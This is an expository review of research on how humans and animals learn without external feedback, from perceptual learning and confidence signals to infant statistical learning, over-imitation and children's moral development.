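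Tolman and Honzik withheld a reward, but their rats could still see the consequences of each turn, namely where it led. The experiment therefore supports the view that an animal can learn what leads to what by observing it. The rats chose the short way only after food gave them a reason to reach one end of the maze.

The more recent *Passive exposure to task-relevant stimuli enhances categorization learning* reports a similar benefit in mice. Those that had passively encountered the stimuli did better when they later had to learn to sort them. They were also better at sorting intermediate stimuli, which the earlier stages of the task had not included. After three more weeks of training, all the groups performed about equally, so the exposure seems to have sped up learning without raising the final level of performance.

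Adults can also be prepared to learn without showing it. *Ready to learn* (2022) reports five experiments in which 438 adults were incidentally exposed to members of unfamiliar categories and then received brief explicit teaching. The exposure helped them learn quickly from the teaching, even when they had shown no sign of robust category learning beforehand. It helped only with categories in which many features went together. If animals with a certain beak also tend to have a certain tail, call and colour, a person can notice the cluster before anyone names it. If only one feature distinguishes the category and many others are irrelevant, exposure alone doesn't show which one matters.

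### Seeing better without a verdict

*Perceptual learning without feedback in non-stationary contexts* (Petrov, Dosher and Lu, 2006) reports an experiment in which the learners had less information to learn from than Tolman's rats. Eighteen adults judged whether a small patch of stripes leaned 10 degrees to the left or right of vertical. The patch appeared for 75 milliseconds inside a grainy texture with its own slant, which they had to ignore. They answered by pressing a key, and the next trial began three-quarters of a second later. They were not told whether they were right, and their answer had no visible effect. The experiment thus tests the stronger reading of "without feedback", in which the learner never observes the results of its actions.

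Each observer made 10,800 of these judgements over nine days. They received feedback, in the form of a sound, only on 26 demonstration trials. To make learning harder, the researchers reversed the slant of the background after the first 300 trials and then after every 2,400. They measured sensitivity by a score called *d*′, which is 0 for someone who cannot tell the two tilts apart and rises as the person improves. The observers' scores roughly doubled. Each reversal lowered their scores by about 15 per cent, but they recovered most of that loss within a few hundred trials.

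In an earlier experiment by Petrov and colleagues, 13 other people had done the same task with feedback on their errors. Their average *d*′ was 1.48, against 1.57 for the people without feedback. An unbiased observer with these scores would be right on about 77 and 78 per cent of trials, and the researchers attribute the small difference to chance. They also found no sign that learning was slower without feedback. People were not randomly assigned to the two conditions, which weakens the comparison, but a large benefit from feedback in this task seems unlikely.

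Feedback did reduce one kind of error. When in doubt, people tended to answer with the slant of the background, which was correct on only half the trials. They gave the background's slant as their answer on 64 per cent of trials without feedback and 57 per cent with it. On the faintest patches, when the patch leaned against the background, people without feedback were right only about a third of the time, averaged over the whole experiment, which is below chance. Their overall sensitivity doubled, but they kept making this systematic mistake, and nothing in the task showed them that they were making it.

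Petrov and colleagues explain both results with a form of Hebbian learning. Their model has 35 units that respond to stripes of different slants and widths, and a decision unit that adds up their signals. After each trial, the connection from a stripe unit to the decision unit changes roughly in proportion to

η*a*(*o* − *ō*)

where *a* is the activity of the stripe unit, *o* is the activity of the decision unit (positive for "right", negative for "left"), *ō* is its long-run average and η is a small learning rate, 0.0016 in their simulations. If a stripe unit is active while the decision leans further right than usual, its connection shifts towards "right". No term in the formula stands for the correct answer. Feedback, when there is any, enters as one more input that pushes *o* in the correct direction before the connections change.

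Such a rule helps only a learner who is already right more often than wrong. Suppose each judgement moves the connections one small step, towards the best setting if the judgement was right and away from it if it was wrong. Someone who is right on 70 trials out of 100 ends up 40 steps closer to the best setting. Someone who is right on 50 ends up where they started, and someone who is right on 40 ends up 20 steps further away. Petrov and colleagues cite earlier experiments that fit this pattern, in which people learned without feedback when the stimuli were easy but not when they were hard. They also cite experiments in which some observers improved without feedback and others did not.

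The model starts with connections that already favour the correct side slightly, which the researchers justify as general knowledge about slants. Adult volunteers have had decades of practice at seeing which way things lean. The experiment shows how they can build on that ability without feedback, but not how they acquired it.

### Confidence in place of reward

The rule in Petrov's model does not depend on whether a particular judgement deserves to be strengthened. A person usually has some idea whether it does, because some judgements feel like guesses and others feel certain. Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback*, investigated whether this feeling can act as a reward.

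Researchers trained 29 women to judge the tilt of a faint striped patch while a scanner recorded their brain activity. On every trial the women first set a slider to show how confident they were, then gave their answer, and never learned whether it was right. The contrast they needed to be right about 80 per cent of the time fell from 8.6 to 7.7 per cent during training, so they could judge fainter patches equally well. Tests before and after training showed an improvement for tilts around the axis they had practised, vertical or horizontal, but not around the other one. This makes it unlikely that they had simply got used to the equipment. The gain specific to the practised axis was still measurable ten weeks later.

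In the researchers' model, the teaching signal is a confidence prediction error, the difference between the confidence a person feels now and the confidence she has come to expect:

δ = *c* − *c̄*

where *c* is her present confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and *c̄* is a running average of her past confidence. After each trial, *c̄* moves a fraction α of the way towards *c*. Suppose a woman expects a confidence of 0.5 and feels 0.8. The error is +0.3, and with α at 0.5 her expectation rises to 0.65. If she then feels only 0.4, the error is −0.25, although 0.4 might have pleased her on a worse day. The model multiplies the Hebbian change by this error. Connections that led to an unusually clear impression get stronger, and connections that led to an unusually murky one get weaker. Confidence itself could not do this, because it is never negative and would strengthen every connection to some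 degree.

This can work only if confidence is related to accuracy. In this experiment, the women were right more often when they were more confident, and performed close to chance when they were least confident. If people learn from their own confidence, those who are better at judging their accuracy should also learn more without feedback. *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback* reports such a link in a different task.

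The brain imaging tested whether any activity in the brain behaves like δ. At the start of a trial, activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives dopamine, rose with the woman's expected confidence, as estimated by the model. When the patch appeared, activity there followed the confidence prediction error, as did activity in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons lie. Earlier studies had found that the same regions respond to unexpected rewards. The researchers also checked that the patch's visibility did not explain the effect. The imaging therefore gives independent support for δ, which would otherwise be inferred only from a model of the women's ratings.

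In the study by Guggenmos and colleagues, women whose left striatum followed the error more strongly tended to improve more. The correlation was 0.40, which corresponds to 16 per cent of the variation in improvement. On the right side, the correlation was 0.27 and not statistically significant. The study doesn't show that the signal caused the learning, and it leaves open whether the signal arises when nobody asks people how confident they are.

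The women in the experiment also had outside help, although they were never told whether their answers were right. On half the training trials, a program scored each answer and adjusted the contrast of the next patch to keep them at about 80 per cent correct. This kept part of the task at a level where most of their judgements were worth strengthening. A teenager gets similar help when her father picks quiet roads for her first driving lessons, even if he never comments on her driving.

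*The value of confidence* (Ptasczynski, Steinecker and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea from perception to choice. In the experiment, 64 people chose repeatedly between symbols that paid different amounts of money. In the first phase, a scratch card showed the winnings after each choice. In the second phase, which lasted between 5 and 15 choices, the card stayed covered, so participants could not see what they had won, but they knew they would receive the money at the end of the experiment. In the third phase, the cards showed the winnings again. Each person completed 11 blocks of this task, each with five new symbols, and some blocks left out the second phase for comparison.

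Accuracy rose from 63 per cent in the first phase to 77 per cent in the third, but it stayed flat while the cards were covered. Confidence rose even during the covered phase, and in the third phase it was still slightly higher than in blocks without a covered phase (0.58 against 0.55). People also tended to become more consistent in their choices while the cards were covered, although the overall trend fell just short of statistical significance. Between the first and second time they saw the same pair of symbols, 19 per cent of people were perfectly consistent, and between the second and third time 64 per cent were.

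The best-fitting of the six models the researchers compared used the same error as before, but applied it to values:

*v* ← *v* + γ(*c* − *c̄*)

where *v* is the value of the symbol the person has just chosen and γ sets how strongly confidence affects it. A choice made with unusual confidence makes the symbol seem more valuable, which leads to more confidence the next time. People whose values responded strongly to real winnings also tended to have a high γ, which suggests that the two kinds of learning share some machinery. Yet this model predicted a small rise in accuracy that did not occur. The only model to predict flat accuracy left the values alone and assumed that people tend to repeat their choices. Ptasczynski and colleagues are accordingly cautious about the exact mechanism.

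People improved at seeing tilts but not at choosing symbols because each new picture in the tilt experiments carried information about the right answer that they could learn from, whereas a symbol carries no information about what it pays. While the cards were covered, people had only their earlier impressions to work with, and confidence could sharpen those impressions without making them more accurate. Similarly, a learner driver who wonders, days later, whether her father approved of her parking may become surer of her answer, but she has no new evidence for it.

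### When practice entrenches a mistake

*Demystifying unsupervised learning*, by Bröker, Holt and colleagues (2024), reviews experiments in which practising without feedback sometimes helped people, sometimes had no effect and sometimes made them worse. They argue that these results are consistent, because such practice strengthens whatever people already tend to do. Whether it helps depends on how well a learner's way of representing things fits the task, which the review calls representation-to-task alignment.

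According to the review, the girl who mistakes woolly goats for sheep would do much better to look at the tail, because goats point theirs upward and sheep cannot. Suppose she associates wool with "sheep" at a strength of 0.6 and a raised tail with "goat" at a strength of 0.4. If each unlabelled guess strengthens the winning association by 0.05, the strengths after eight woolly goats are 1.0 and 0.4. At the start, a single correction that moved each strength by 0.15 would have changed her answer. Now she needs more than one, and she is more confident than before. A girl who started with the two strengths reversed would get steadily better from seeing the same animals, with no more help.

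In a category-learning task, Bröker, Love and Dayan (2022, *When unsupervised training benefits category learning*) mixed trials with feedback and trials without it. The trials without feedback helped learners whose existing knowledge reflected the structure of the categories, but could harm others, so the material alone could not explain the difference. Averaging over all the learners might have suggested that practice without feedback has no effect.

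The starting representation matters so much because an unlabelled example cannot show a learner that she is wrong. She can see which features an animal has but must guess which category it belongs to. Her guess is usually right if the categories form well-separated clusters in her mind. Bröker, Holt and colleagues point to the same condition in machine learning, where a program that groups unlabelled data recovers the true categories only if similar items belong to the same one.

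Much of the evidence in the review follows this pattern. People learn to tell categories apart equally well with or without feedback when the members of each category are similar, but they need feedback when the members vary a lot. Without feedback, they can find categories that differ on one dimension, such as length, but they generally fail when they have to combine two. They learn simple words from exposure to an artificial language, but not complicated grammar. When they never learn the outcome of a decision, they may also treat their prediction as if the outcome had confirmed it, and this helps stereotypes persist among people who avoid the stereotyped group.

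The timing of feedback matters for the same reason. The review describes a laboratory study of a motor skill in which the experimenters stopped giving feedback either early, while people were still making large errors, or later, when the errors had become small. People who lost feedback early got worse, while those who lost it later kept the skill or improved. This suggests how a small amount of correction can have a large effect. If a parent's early corrections give a learner roughly the right idea of how to take a bend, she can refine it through her own practice, although the same practice would have entrenched a bad habit if she had started it earlier.

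Some findings fit the theory less well. Tests without feedback, given during a course of teaching, usually help people learn, and a meta-analysis found them about as helpful as tests with feedback. Bröker and colleagues suggest that harm to weaker learners may have gone unreported. Results from rodents also fit less well, because earlier exposure helps rodents most with stimuli that are hard to tell apart and can slow their learning with easy ones, whereas people show the opposite pattern. One proposed explanation is that animals learn to ignore things that have not mattered so far, while human volunteers know they are in an experiment and keep paying attention.

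The review's reasoning may also be circular. The experimenters rarely measured how participants represented the task, so the review infers alignment from how easy the task was or how well people did at the start. If good performance is taken as evidence of a good representation, it is less surprising that good representations go with later success. The prediction could still have been wrong, because people who started well might not have improved without feedback, or people who started badly might have corrected themselves. But a direct test would have to measure the representations first and then predict who will improve and who will get worse.

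### Does frequent feedback create dependence?

In 1984 Alan Salmoni, Richard Schmidt and Charles Walter argued that a learner can get too much correction, even if early correction helps. Their guidance hypothesis relies on the distinction between learning and performance that Tolman's experiments on rats made famous. A person practising a throw can feel her movement, but Faßbender (2023) explains in *Feedback processing in cognitive and motor tasks* that this sensation is usually more ambiguous than the flight of the ball or a coach's comment. If the coach reports the error after every throw, she can rely on his reports and pay little attention to the sensation. She then throws well while he is there but badly after he leaves.

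McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021) describe this as a principle that textbooks teach. To test it, an experimenter might have two groups practise 100 throws each, one with a report after every throw and the other with a report after every second throw. A day later, everyone would throw without reports. The hypothesis predicts that the first group will do better during practice but worse the next day. If it were true, correcting a learner could prevent her from learning to correct herself, which would matter a great deal for how judgement develops.

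The same researchers pooled the experiments in *Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning* (2022) and found no significant effect of less frequent feedback, either during practice or afterwards. Results varied widely between studies, and none of the factors the researchers examined explained why. Most studies also appeared far too small to detect a realistic effect.

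*Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* gives figures for the same question, probably from many of the same studies. Many of the 74 eligible articles lacked the necessary data, so the calculation used 37 studies with 1,145 participants. The advantage of less frequent feedback was 0.06 standard deviations straight after practice and 0.21 about a day later, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.47).

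An advantage of 0.21 would mean that a randomly chosen person from the group with less feedback outperforms one from the other group about 56 per cent of the time. The average study had 31 participants. If it split them into two equal groups, it had less than a 10 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. An 80 per cent chance would have required about 350 people in each group. So dozens of experiments have not established that frequent feedback creates dependence, but they could easily have missed a modest effect. A father who keeps quiet may help his daughter learn to judge for herself, but this research provides little evidence that he will.

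### A few sessions and a lifetime

The experiments on adults are short compared with the time judgement takes to develop. Petrov's observers practised for nine days, and the people with the covered scratch cards made at most 15 choices in a row without seeing the result. In the simulations by Ptasczynski and colleagues, confidence changed accuracy by no more than about one percentage point in ten trials. That is too small to detect in 15 choices, and nobody knows whether it would add up over ten thousand choices or level off. One exploratory analysis found that people's ratings of the symbols drifted further apart when the covered phase was longer.

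The volunteers also knew what counted as a right answer. An experimenter had told them to report the tilt or to earn as much money as possible, and they could apply that standard even when nobody told them whether they had met it. A new driver has to work out part of the standard herself, including how much of a gap is enough and whether arriving two minutes earlier is worth a tighter one.

Finally, autonomous judgement includes getting better at assessing one's own actions. The women in the scanner became better at seeing tilts, and their confidence matched their accuracy fairly well, but the experiment was not designed to test whether that match improved with practice. In the scratch-card experiment, participants became more confident while their accuracy did not change, so their self-assessment became less accurate.

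## Experiments and interviews with children

Infants lack the decades of practice and the instructions that helped the adult volunteers, so experiments with infants can show what people learn before anyone could have corrected them. Experiments with older children can show what adults add to that learning.

### Finding words

Speakers rarely pause between words, so an infant has to find out where a word ends before she can learn what it means. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, tested whether infants could do this from the order of the syllables alone. They invented four words, *bidaku*, *padoti*, *golabu* and *tupiro*, and a synthesiser recited them in random order for two minutes, in a monotone and without a break. The only clue to the boundaries was the transitional probability, the chance that one syllable follows another:

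P(*Y* after *X*) = number of times *XY* occurs ÷ number of times *X* occurs

Each word occurred 45 times. The syllable *da* followed *bi* every time, so the transitional probability within the word was 45/45, or 1. *Ku* ended the word, so any of the other three words could come next. *Pa* followed *ku* about 15 times, so that probability was about 15/45, or 1/3. An infant who detects this drop in probability can tell where the word ends.

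Infants can't report what they have learned, so the researchers timed how long they listened. Each recording played for as long as the infant looked towards it. In one of the two experiments, 24 infants listened for an average of 6.77 seconds to words and 7.60 seconds to "part-words", which straddle a word boundary as *kupado* does. The difference means that the infants could tell words from part-words, but not that they recognised the words as words.

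The words had also occurred three times as often as the part-words, so the infants might have grown tired of them. The same researchers controlled for this in *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants* by making some words more common than others, so that the words and part-words in the test had occurred equally often. The infants still listened longer to the part-words.

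According to *Statistical learning* (Aslin, 2017), statistical learning involves no instruction, reinforcement or feedback, and has been confirmed dozens of times across different senses and species. *Statistical language learning in neonates revealed by event-related brain potentials* reports two experiments, each with 15 newborns, nearly all under three days old. Recordings of their brain activity showed that their brains separated a stream of speech into word-like units. According to *Sleeping neonates track transitional probabilities in speech*, however, newborns retain only the first syllable of each word. In *Testing the Limits of Statistical Learning for Word Segmentation*, Johnson and Tyler (2010) found that infants of five and a half and eight months succeeded when all the invented words were equally long but failed when the lengths varied, as they do in real languages. It is therefore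 uncertain how much of a real vocabulary children could find this way.

In these experiments, each syllable can serve as the correct answer to a guess about what comes next. Nobody tells the infants whether they are right, and nothing they do changes the order of the syllables. They learn what follows what, as Tolman's rats did in the maze without food, but the syllables give them nothing to judge as better or worse.

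### Surprise and learning progress

In *Observing the Unexpected Enhances Infants' Learning and Exploration*, Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson (2015) investigated whether surprise guides what infants choose to look at and pick up. They tested 110 infants aged 11 months in four experiments. In one event, a ball rolled down a ramp and behind a screen. When the experimenter removed the screen, some infants saw that a wall had stopped the ball, while others saw the ball on the far side of the wall, as if it had passed through.

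According to *Dogs' expectations about occlusion events*, infants who had seen an impossible event explored the object more and were more likely to learn something new about it, such as the sound it made. How they explored also depended on what they had seen. They tended to bang a ball that had apparently gone through a wall, which tests whether it is solid, and to drop an object that had apparently floated in the air, which tests whether it falls. The infants' own actions produced the consequences they observed, and a prediction error seems to have guided their choice of actions.

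Developmental psychologists disagree about how much to infer from infants' looking. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* explains that expected and unexpected events always differ in appearance too, so infants may look longer at one because of its visual features alone. The banging and dropping are harder to explain this way, because each action matched the particular expectation that had failed. In a later study from Feigenson's laboratory, *Violations of Expectation Trigger Infants to Search for Explanations* (Perez and Feigenson, 2022), infants lost their special interest in the object once they saw an explanation, such as a gap in the wall. This also supports the view that infants were responding to the failed expectation, but evidence from other laboratories would be stronger support.

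Infants also don't seem to attend most to whatever is most random. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 72 infants aged seven and eight months sequences of events and calculated how improbable each event was, given the ones before it. The infants were most likely to look away from very predictable or very improbable events.

Francesco Poli and colleagues (2020), in *Infants Tailor Their Attention to Maximize Learning*, tested whether infants follow learning progress itself. About 50 eight-month-olds watched shapes appear in different parts of a screen while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers compared the infants with an ideal learner, a program that updates its expectations as well as the evidence allows. They measured its progress by information gain, which is how far a new event changes the learner's estimates:

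gain = Σ *p*′ log₂(*p*′/*p*)

where *p* is the estimated probability of a location before the event, *p*′ is the estimate afterwards, and the sum runs over all the locations.

Suppose a shape can appear in any of four corners. A simple learner starts each corner with a count of one, adds one for every appearance and divides by the total. When the shape first appears in the top left corner, the estimate for that corner rises from 1/4 to 2/5, and the information gain is 0.078 bits. If the shape keeps appearing in that corner, the gain from the tenth appearance is only 0.001 bits. Suppose instead that the shape moves at random and has appeared ten times in each corner. The next appearance is as surprising as the first, since its probability is again 1/4, but the gain is only about 0.001 bits. A learner who followed learning progress would therefore give up on both sequences.

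Poli and colleagues found that the infants were more likely to look away as the ideal learner's progress fell. The infants may not calculate information gain, since a simpler habit could produce much the same behaviour, but they attend roughly to what they can learn from. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* reports an experiment with several sequences whose early events were the most informative. Infants learned to give less weight to the later, less relevant events. They became better at judging which evidence deserved their attention. This is close to autonomous judgement, but it concerns the value of evidence rather than of actions.

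### Watching and copying adults

Adults can change what an infant expects without evaluating anything the infant does. Wu, Merrick and Gweon (2024), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, tested 156 infants between 12 and 18 months old. An experimenter drew a ball from a box of red and white balls, looked at it, and made a surprised or an unsurprised face before showing it to the infant. After an unsurprised face, infants looked longer at a ball of the rarer colour, as earlier experiments would predict. After a surprised face, this difference disappeared or reversed. Apparently the infants inferred from the experimenter's face that the ball was probably unusual, and changed their expectation before seeing it.

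Infants also ask for information by pointing. *Infants Learn What They Want to Learn* reports that they learn better when an adult responds with information about what they chose to point at.

A child can see how an adult does something, but imitation alone gives her no feedback on her own attempt, so she must compare it with what she remembers. In *Causal Knowledge and Imitation/Emulation Switching in Chimpanzees and Children* (2005), Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten studied how closely children copy a demonstration. A person used a stick to get a reward out of a box, but included useless steps, such as poking the stick into a hole in the top. A barrier under the hole kept the stick away from the reward, but it could be seen only when the box was transparent rather than opaque.

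A dozen young chimpanzees copied the useless steps on the opaque box and mostly left them out on the transparent one, while children aged three and four copied them on both. The groups were small, but other researchers have found the same tendency, called over-imitation, many times. In *The Hidden Structure of Overimitation* (2007), Lyons, Young and Keil told children aged three to five to leave out anything silly or unnecessary, but the children still copied the useless steps. Nielsen and Tomaselli (2010) found over-imitation in Bushman children in southern Africa as well as in Australian children.

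Researchers disagree about why children copy unnecessary steps. Lyons and colleagues think children assume that an adult's deliberate actions are necessary for the result. Others think children want to be like the adult, or treat the steps as a rule for how the task should be done. On any of these accounts, children let an adult's example outweigh what they can see for themselves. Copying every step wastes time on a transparent box, but it helps a learner who can't see why a step matters, as in Henrich's example of seal hunting.

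This makes it hard to accept Sutton's view that imitation is a small addition to trial and error, but the order in which the abilities develop supports him. Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, tested 106 infants four times in their first nine weeks. They found no good evidence that the infants copied any of the gestures, such as sticking out the tongue, that psychologists had long believed newborns copy. Infants move their hands and eyes for months before they can copy much, and a four-year-old can imitate a poke with a stick only because she has already learned to control her arm. Sutton therefore seems right that learning does not start with imitation. By the age of three, however, imitation guides much of what children attempt, and they work out the movements by trial and error.

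### What a demonstration can cost

A child who relies on an adult may stop exploring on her own. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) tested 85 children aged four to six in a science museum. They built a toy out of coloured pipes, with a tube that squeaked when pulled, a hidden light, a pad that played notes and a mirror that reversed the child's face.

For one group, the experimenter announced that she would show them how the toy worked, made it squeak and said, "This is how my toy works!" She did the same for another group but then interrupted herself to go and write something down. With a third group, she pretended that she had just found the toy and had made it squeak by accident. She did not make the toy squeak for the last group. She then invited all the children to play and find out how the toy worked.

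| What the child saw | Minutes of play | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete demonstration | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| Interrupted demonstration | 3.0 | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| Apparent accident | 2.2 | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| No squeak | 3.4 | 6.2 | 1.15 |

Children who had seen the complete demonstration spent 68 per cent of their time on the squeaking tube, while those who had seen the accident spent 38 per cent. The group that saw the accident played for hardly any longer and still found more, so the children who saw the demonstration did not lack time to explore.

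Bonawitz and colleagues consider this rational. Suppose a child initially thinks it equally likely that the toy only squeaks and that it does four things. If the toy only squeaks, a helpful adult will always show only the squeak. If it does four things, she might stop after one of them one time in ten. If she finishes the demonstration having shown only the squeak, the probability that the toy only squeaks rises from 0.5 to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. An accidental squeak is equally likely with either toy, so it leaves the probability at 0.5. The child's reasoning is sound, but it wrongly assumes that the experimenter is being helpful, when in fact she knew about the other functions and deliberately did not show them.

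The researchers tested this explanation with 64 more children of the same ages. Some saw the demonstration themselves, others watched the experimenter give it to another child or to their own parent, and the rest heard her say to herself that she liked making her toy squeak. A child can assume that another child needs to learn the same things, but a parent may already know a lot. As the researchers predicted, children found fewer of the other functions on average after a demonstration to themselves (0.50) or to another child (0.75) than after a demonstration to their parent (1.31) or the experimenter's remark to herself (1.00). The researchers could not rule out that children paid less attention when the pupil was their parent, although these children learned about the squeak as well as the others did.

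The effect of a demonstration appeared in both experiments, but each involved one toy and a few minutes of play, mostly with white, middle-class children. The toy was also designed to put teaching at a disadvantage. A teacher who demonstrated all four functions would have left little to discover. Bonawitz and colleagues accept this, and suggest that letting children investigate before teaching them may help when the teacher knows little or nobody knows much. In *Sins of Omission* (2014), Gweon and colleagues found that older children, aged six and seven, compensated for incomplete teaching by exploring a toy more widely when they knew the teacher had left out some of its functions.

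The same reasoning applies to correction. If a teenager believes that her father would mention any mistake in her driving, she will take his silence after a bend as approval, even if he was only watching the mirror. Someone who corrects only some mistakes can therefore mislead a learner without saying anything false.

### What a reward can cost

A reward can change what a child wants, as well as what she believes. According to *The roots of human altruism* (2008), many infants fetch out-of-reach objects and open cabinets for other people from 14 to 18 months of age, whether or not an adult rewards them. Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, tested how rewards from an adult affect this tendency to help.

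An experimenter at a desk dropped things such as pens and paper balls, then reached for them without success. Children were randomly assigned to three groups, which differed in how she responded when a child handed an object back. In one group she gave the child a cube that worked an attractive jingling machine, and said, "For this, you get a cube." In another she thanked and praised the child. In the third she took the object and carried on without a word. Once a child had helped five times, the experimenter stopped responding to help in all three groups, and a musical toy in the opposite corner gave the child an appealing alternative to helping.

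Over the next nine trials, children who had received cubes helped 53 per cent of the time, those who had received praise 81 per cent, and those who had received no response 89 per cent. The last group is the most interesting for learning without feedback, because these children kept helping even though no one responded to their help at any point.

Warneken and Tomasello conclude that infants have an intrinsic motive to help and that a material reward can weaken it. They compare their result to a study by Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973), in which children aged three to five who liked drawing became less interested in it after drawing for a promised reward. Temporal-difference learning could also explain the result. A missing cube produces a negative prediction error in a child who has come to expect one, as missing juice did in the monkeys, but not in a child who never got a cube. The children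 may have been reacting to the missing cube, without any loss of their original wish to help. Testing the children a week later, or with a different person, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The experiment was also small, with 12 children in each group, and included only children who already helped readily. Of the 54 who came, 13 never helped and 5 helped too seldom to continue. Rewards might affect such children differently. Later evidence points in the same direction but does not repeat the experiment exactly. *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016) found that rewards also reduced children's willingness to share at a cost to themselves. In *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (2024), a student replication with four-year-olds, none of the rewarded children stopped cooperating. The original result was similar in this respect, as only 2 of the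 36 German children stopped helping altogether.

### Do infants judge right and wrong?

A child who misjudges whether a ball is solid can find out by banging it. Moral judgement is a harder test for learning without external feedback, because no observation shows directly that taking another child's toy was wrong. The child can see the other child crying, but something in her has to treat the crying as a reason against taking the toy. If infants preferred kind behaviour to unkind behaviour before adults could have taught them to, they would have an internal evaluator for moral learning.

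Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) argued in *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* that infants judge others by how they treat a third party before they can speak. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. The researchers then offered the infants both characters. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. When the object on the hill had no eyes and did not move by itself, the infants showed no such preference, so they did not seem to be simply choosing upward movement.

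Other laboratories got mixed results. *Infants' Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents* (Margoni and Surian, 2018), a meta-analysis of several kinds of experiment, estimated that about two in three infants choose the kinder character. ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories, then repeated the hill experiment on a much larger scale in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, which the journal corrected in 2025. The consortium registered its methods in advance and tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories. Of these, 567 met the criteria for analysis, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. In the version with a climber, 49 per cent chose the helper.

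With some 300 infants in that version, chance could shift the result by about six percentage points either way. The original rate of 93 per cent and a rate of two in three are both far outside that range. The consortium concluded that the preference is weaker than researchers had thought, absent, or develops later. The results may differ because its infants watched films, whereas those in 2007 watched live puppets, but a moral sense that failed when infants watched films would be a fragile basis for judgement. Infants may still evaluate behaviour in other settings, but the hill experiment no longer provides good evidence that they do.

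### Separating wrongs from broken conventions

Children start to distinguish kinds of rules soon after they can answer questions about them. For *Preschool Children's Conceptions of Moral and Social Rules* (1981), Judith Smetana interviewed 44 American children between about two and a half and nearly five. She showed them pictures of ten misdeeds familiar from nursery school. Some, such as hitting, harmed another child, while others, such as not sitting in the right place at story time, broke a convention. She asked how bad each one was, whether it deserved punishment, and whether it would be all right if there were no rule against it or if it happened elsewhere.

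The children considered the moral wrongs more serious and more deserving of punishment. They were also more likely to say that hitting would still be wrong without a rule, while sitting in the wrong place would then be acceptable. So they did not think everything adults forbid is wrong for the same reason. They could apply a standard to an imagined case in which no adult had given a verdict.

Such interviews show which distinctions children make but not how they learned them. Children may have learned the difference from adults, who may talk about the victim's pain when a child hits someone and about the rule when a child sits in the wrong seat. Young children may also struggle to say what would be wrong if there were no rule, although confusion alone is unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern.

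Many later interviews have found the distinction, but people don't always draw it in the same place. In *Culture and Moral Development* (1987), Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller found that children and adults in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar treated many rules about food, dress and ritual as binding in the way that Americans treat rules against harm. A child can see harm to a victim without instruction, and such harm seems to matter in most places. Which other acts count as wrong depends more on what the people around the child teach.

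### Inferring a rule from a few examples

Adults name only a few of the acts that a rule forbids, so a child must extend the rule to new cases. In *Rational Rules* (2021), the philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that people do this by statistical inference. If a narrow rule and a broad rule are both consistent with the examples, the narrow one explains them better, because the broad one would probably have produced a wider range.

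Suppose a boy has seen his teacher object three times, each time to a child who had thrown something on the floor. The rule might forbid only throwing things on the floor, or it might also forbid leaving them there, whoever threw them. If the narrow rule covers 10 situations and the broad rule covers those and 10 more, the chance that three random breaches of the broad rule would all involve throwing is ½ × ½ × ½, or 1/8. Under the narrow rule it is 1. If the boy started out undecided, he should now favour the narrow rule by eight to one. Most of the examples people see are of someone doing something, and Nichols uses this reasoning to explain why they learn more rules against causing harm than rules requiring them to prevent it.

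He also argues that learners draw conclusions about cases that nobody has mentioned. People who have encountered only prohibitions assume that anything else is allowed, while those who have encountered only permissions assume it is forbidden. The preschoolers reasoned the same way when they expected no more from the squeaking toy. Both inferences assume that the examples are a fair sample, so the boy will infer too narrow a rule if a teacher happens to notice only throwing.

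Most of Nichols's own experiments tested how adults learn made-up rules. They show that people can make such inferences, but not whether children acquire their first rules this way. If children do, a small amount of correction can support judgement over a wide range of cases. They would still depend on a few external verdicts, though, and they could infer a household's cruel rules as accurately as good ones, so inferring a rule would not show them whether it is good.

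### Adults, peers and autonomy

Jean Piaget's *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932) centres on the ability to judge the rules themselves. Piaget asked Swiss boys to teach him marbles, then asked them where the rules came from and whether anyone could change them. Younger boys often said the rules came from their fathers or other elders and could not be changed, although they broke the rules freely in play. Boys of about ten or older thought they could change any rule if all the players agreed.

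He also told children stories in pairs. In one story, a boy opens a door and accidentally breaks 15 cups behind it. In the other, a boy breaks one cup while trying to steal jam. Younger children tended to call the boy who had broken more cups naughtier, while older children judged the boys by what they had been trying to do.

Piaget attributed both changes to the child's relationships. A child respects her parents but is not their equal, so she accepts their rules as given. Children her own age can't simply command one another, so if she wants the others to agree with her, she has to see their side and give reasons. Piaget concluded that autonomy grows more from this cooperation than from adult constraint, which can even delay it. On this view, people learn to judge for themselves partly because they don't have to accept the other players' verdicts.

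Piaget had better evidence that children's moral judgements change with age than that spending time with other children causes the change. Ten-year-olds have spent more time with other children than six-year-olds, but they have also had more schooling, and they reason and remember better. His stories about cups were also difficult, because the child with the worse intention did less damage. In *Factors Influencing Young Children's Use of Motives and Outcomes as Moral Criteria*, Nelson (1980) made the characters' motives easier to follow, and even three-year-olds took them into account, so Piaget's interviews had underestimated young children.

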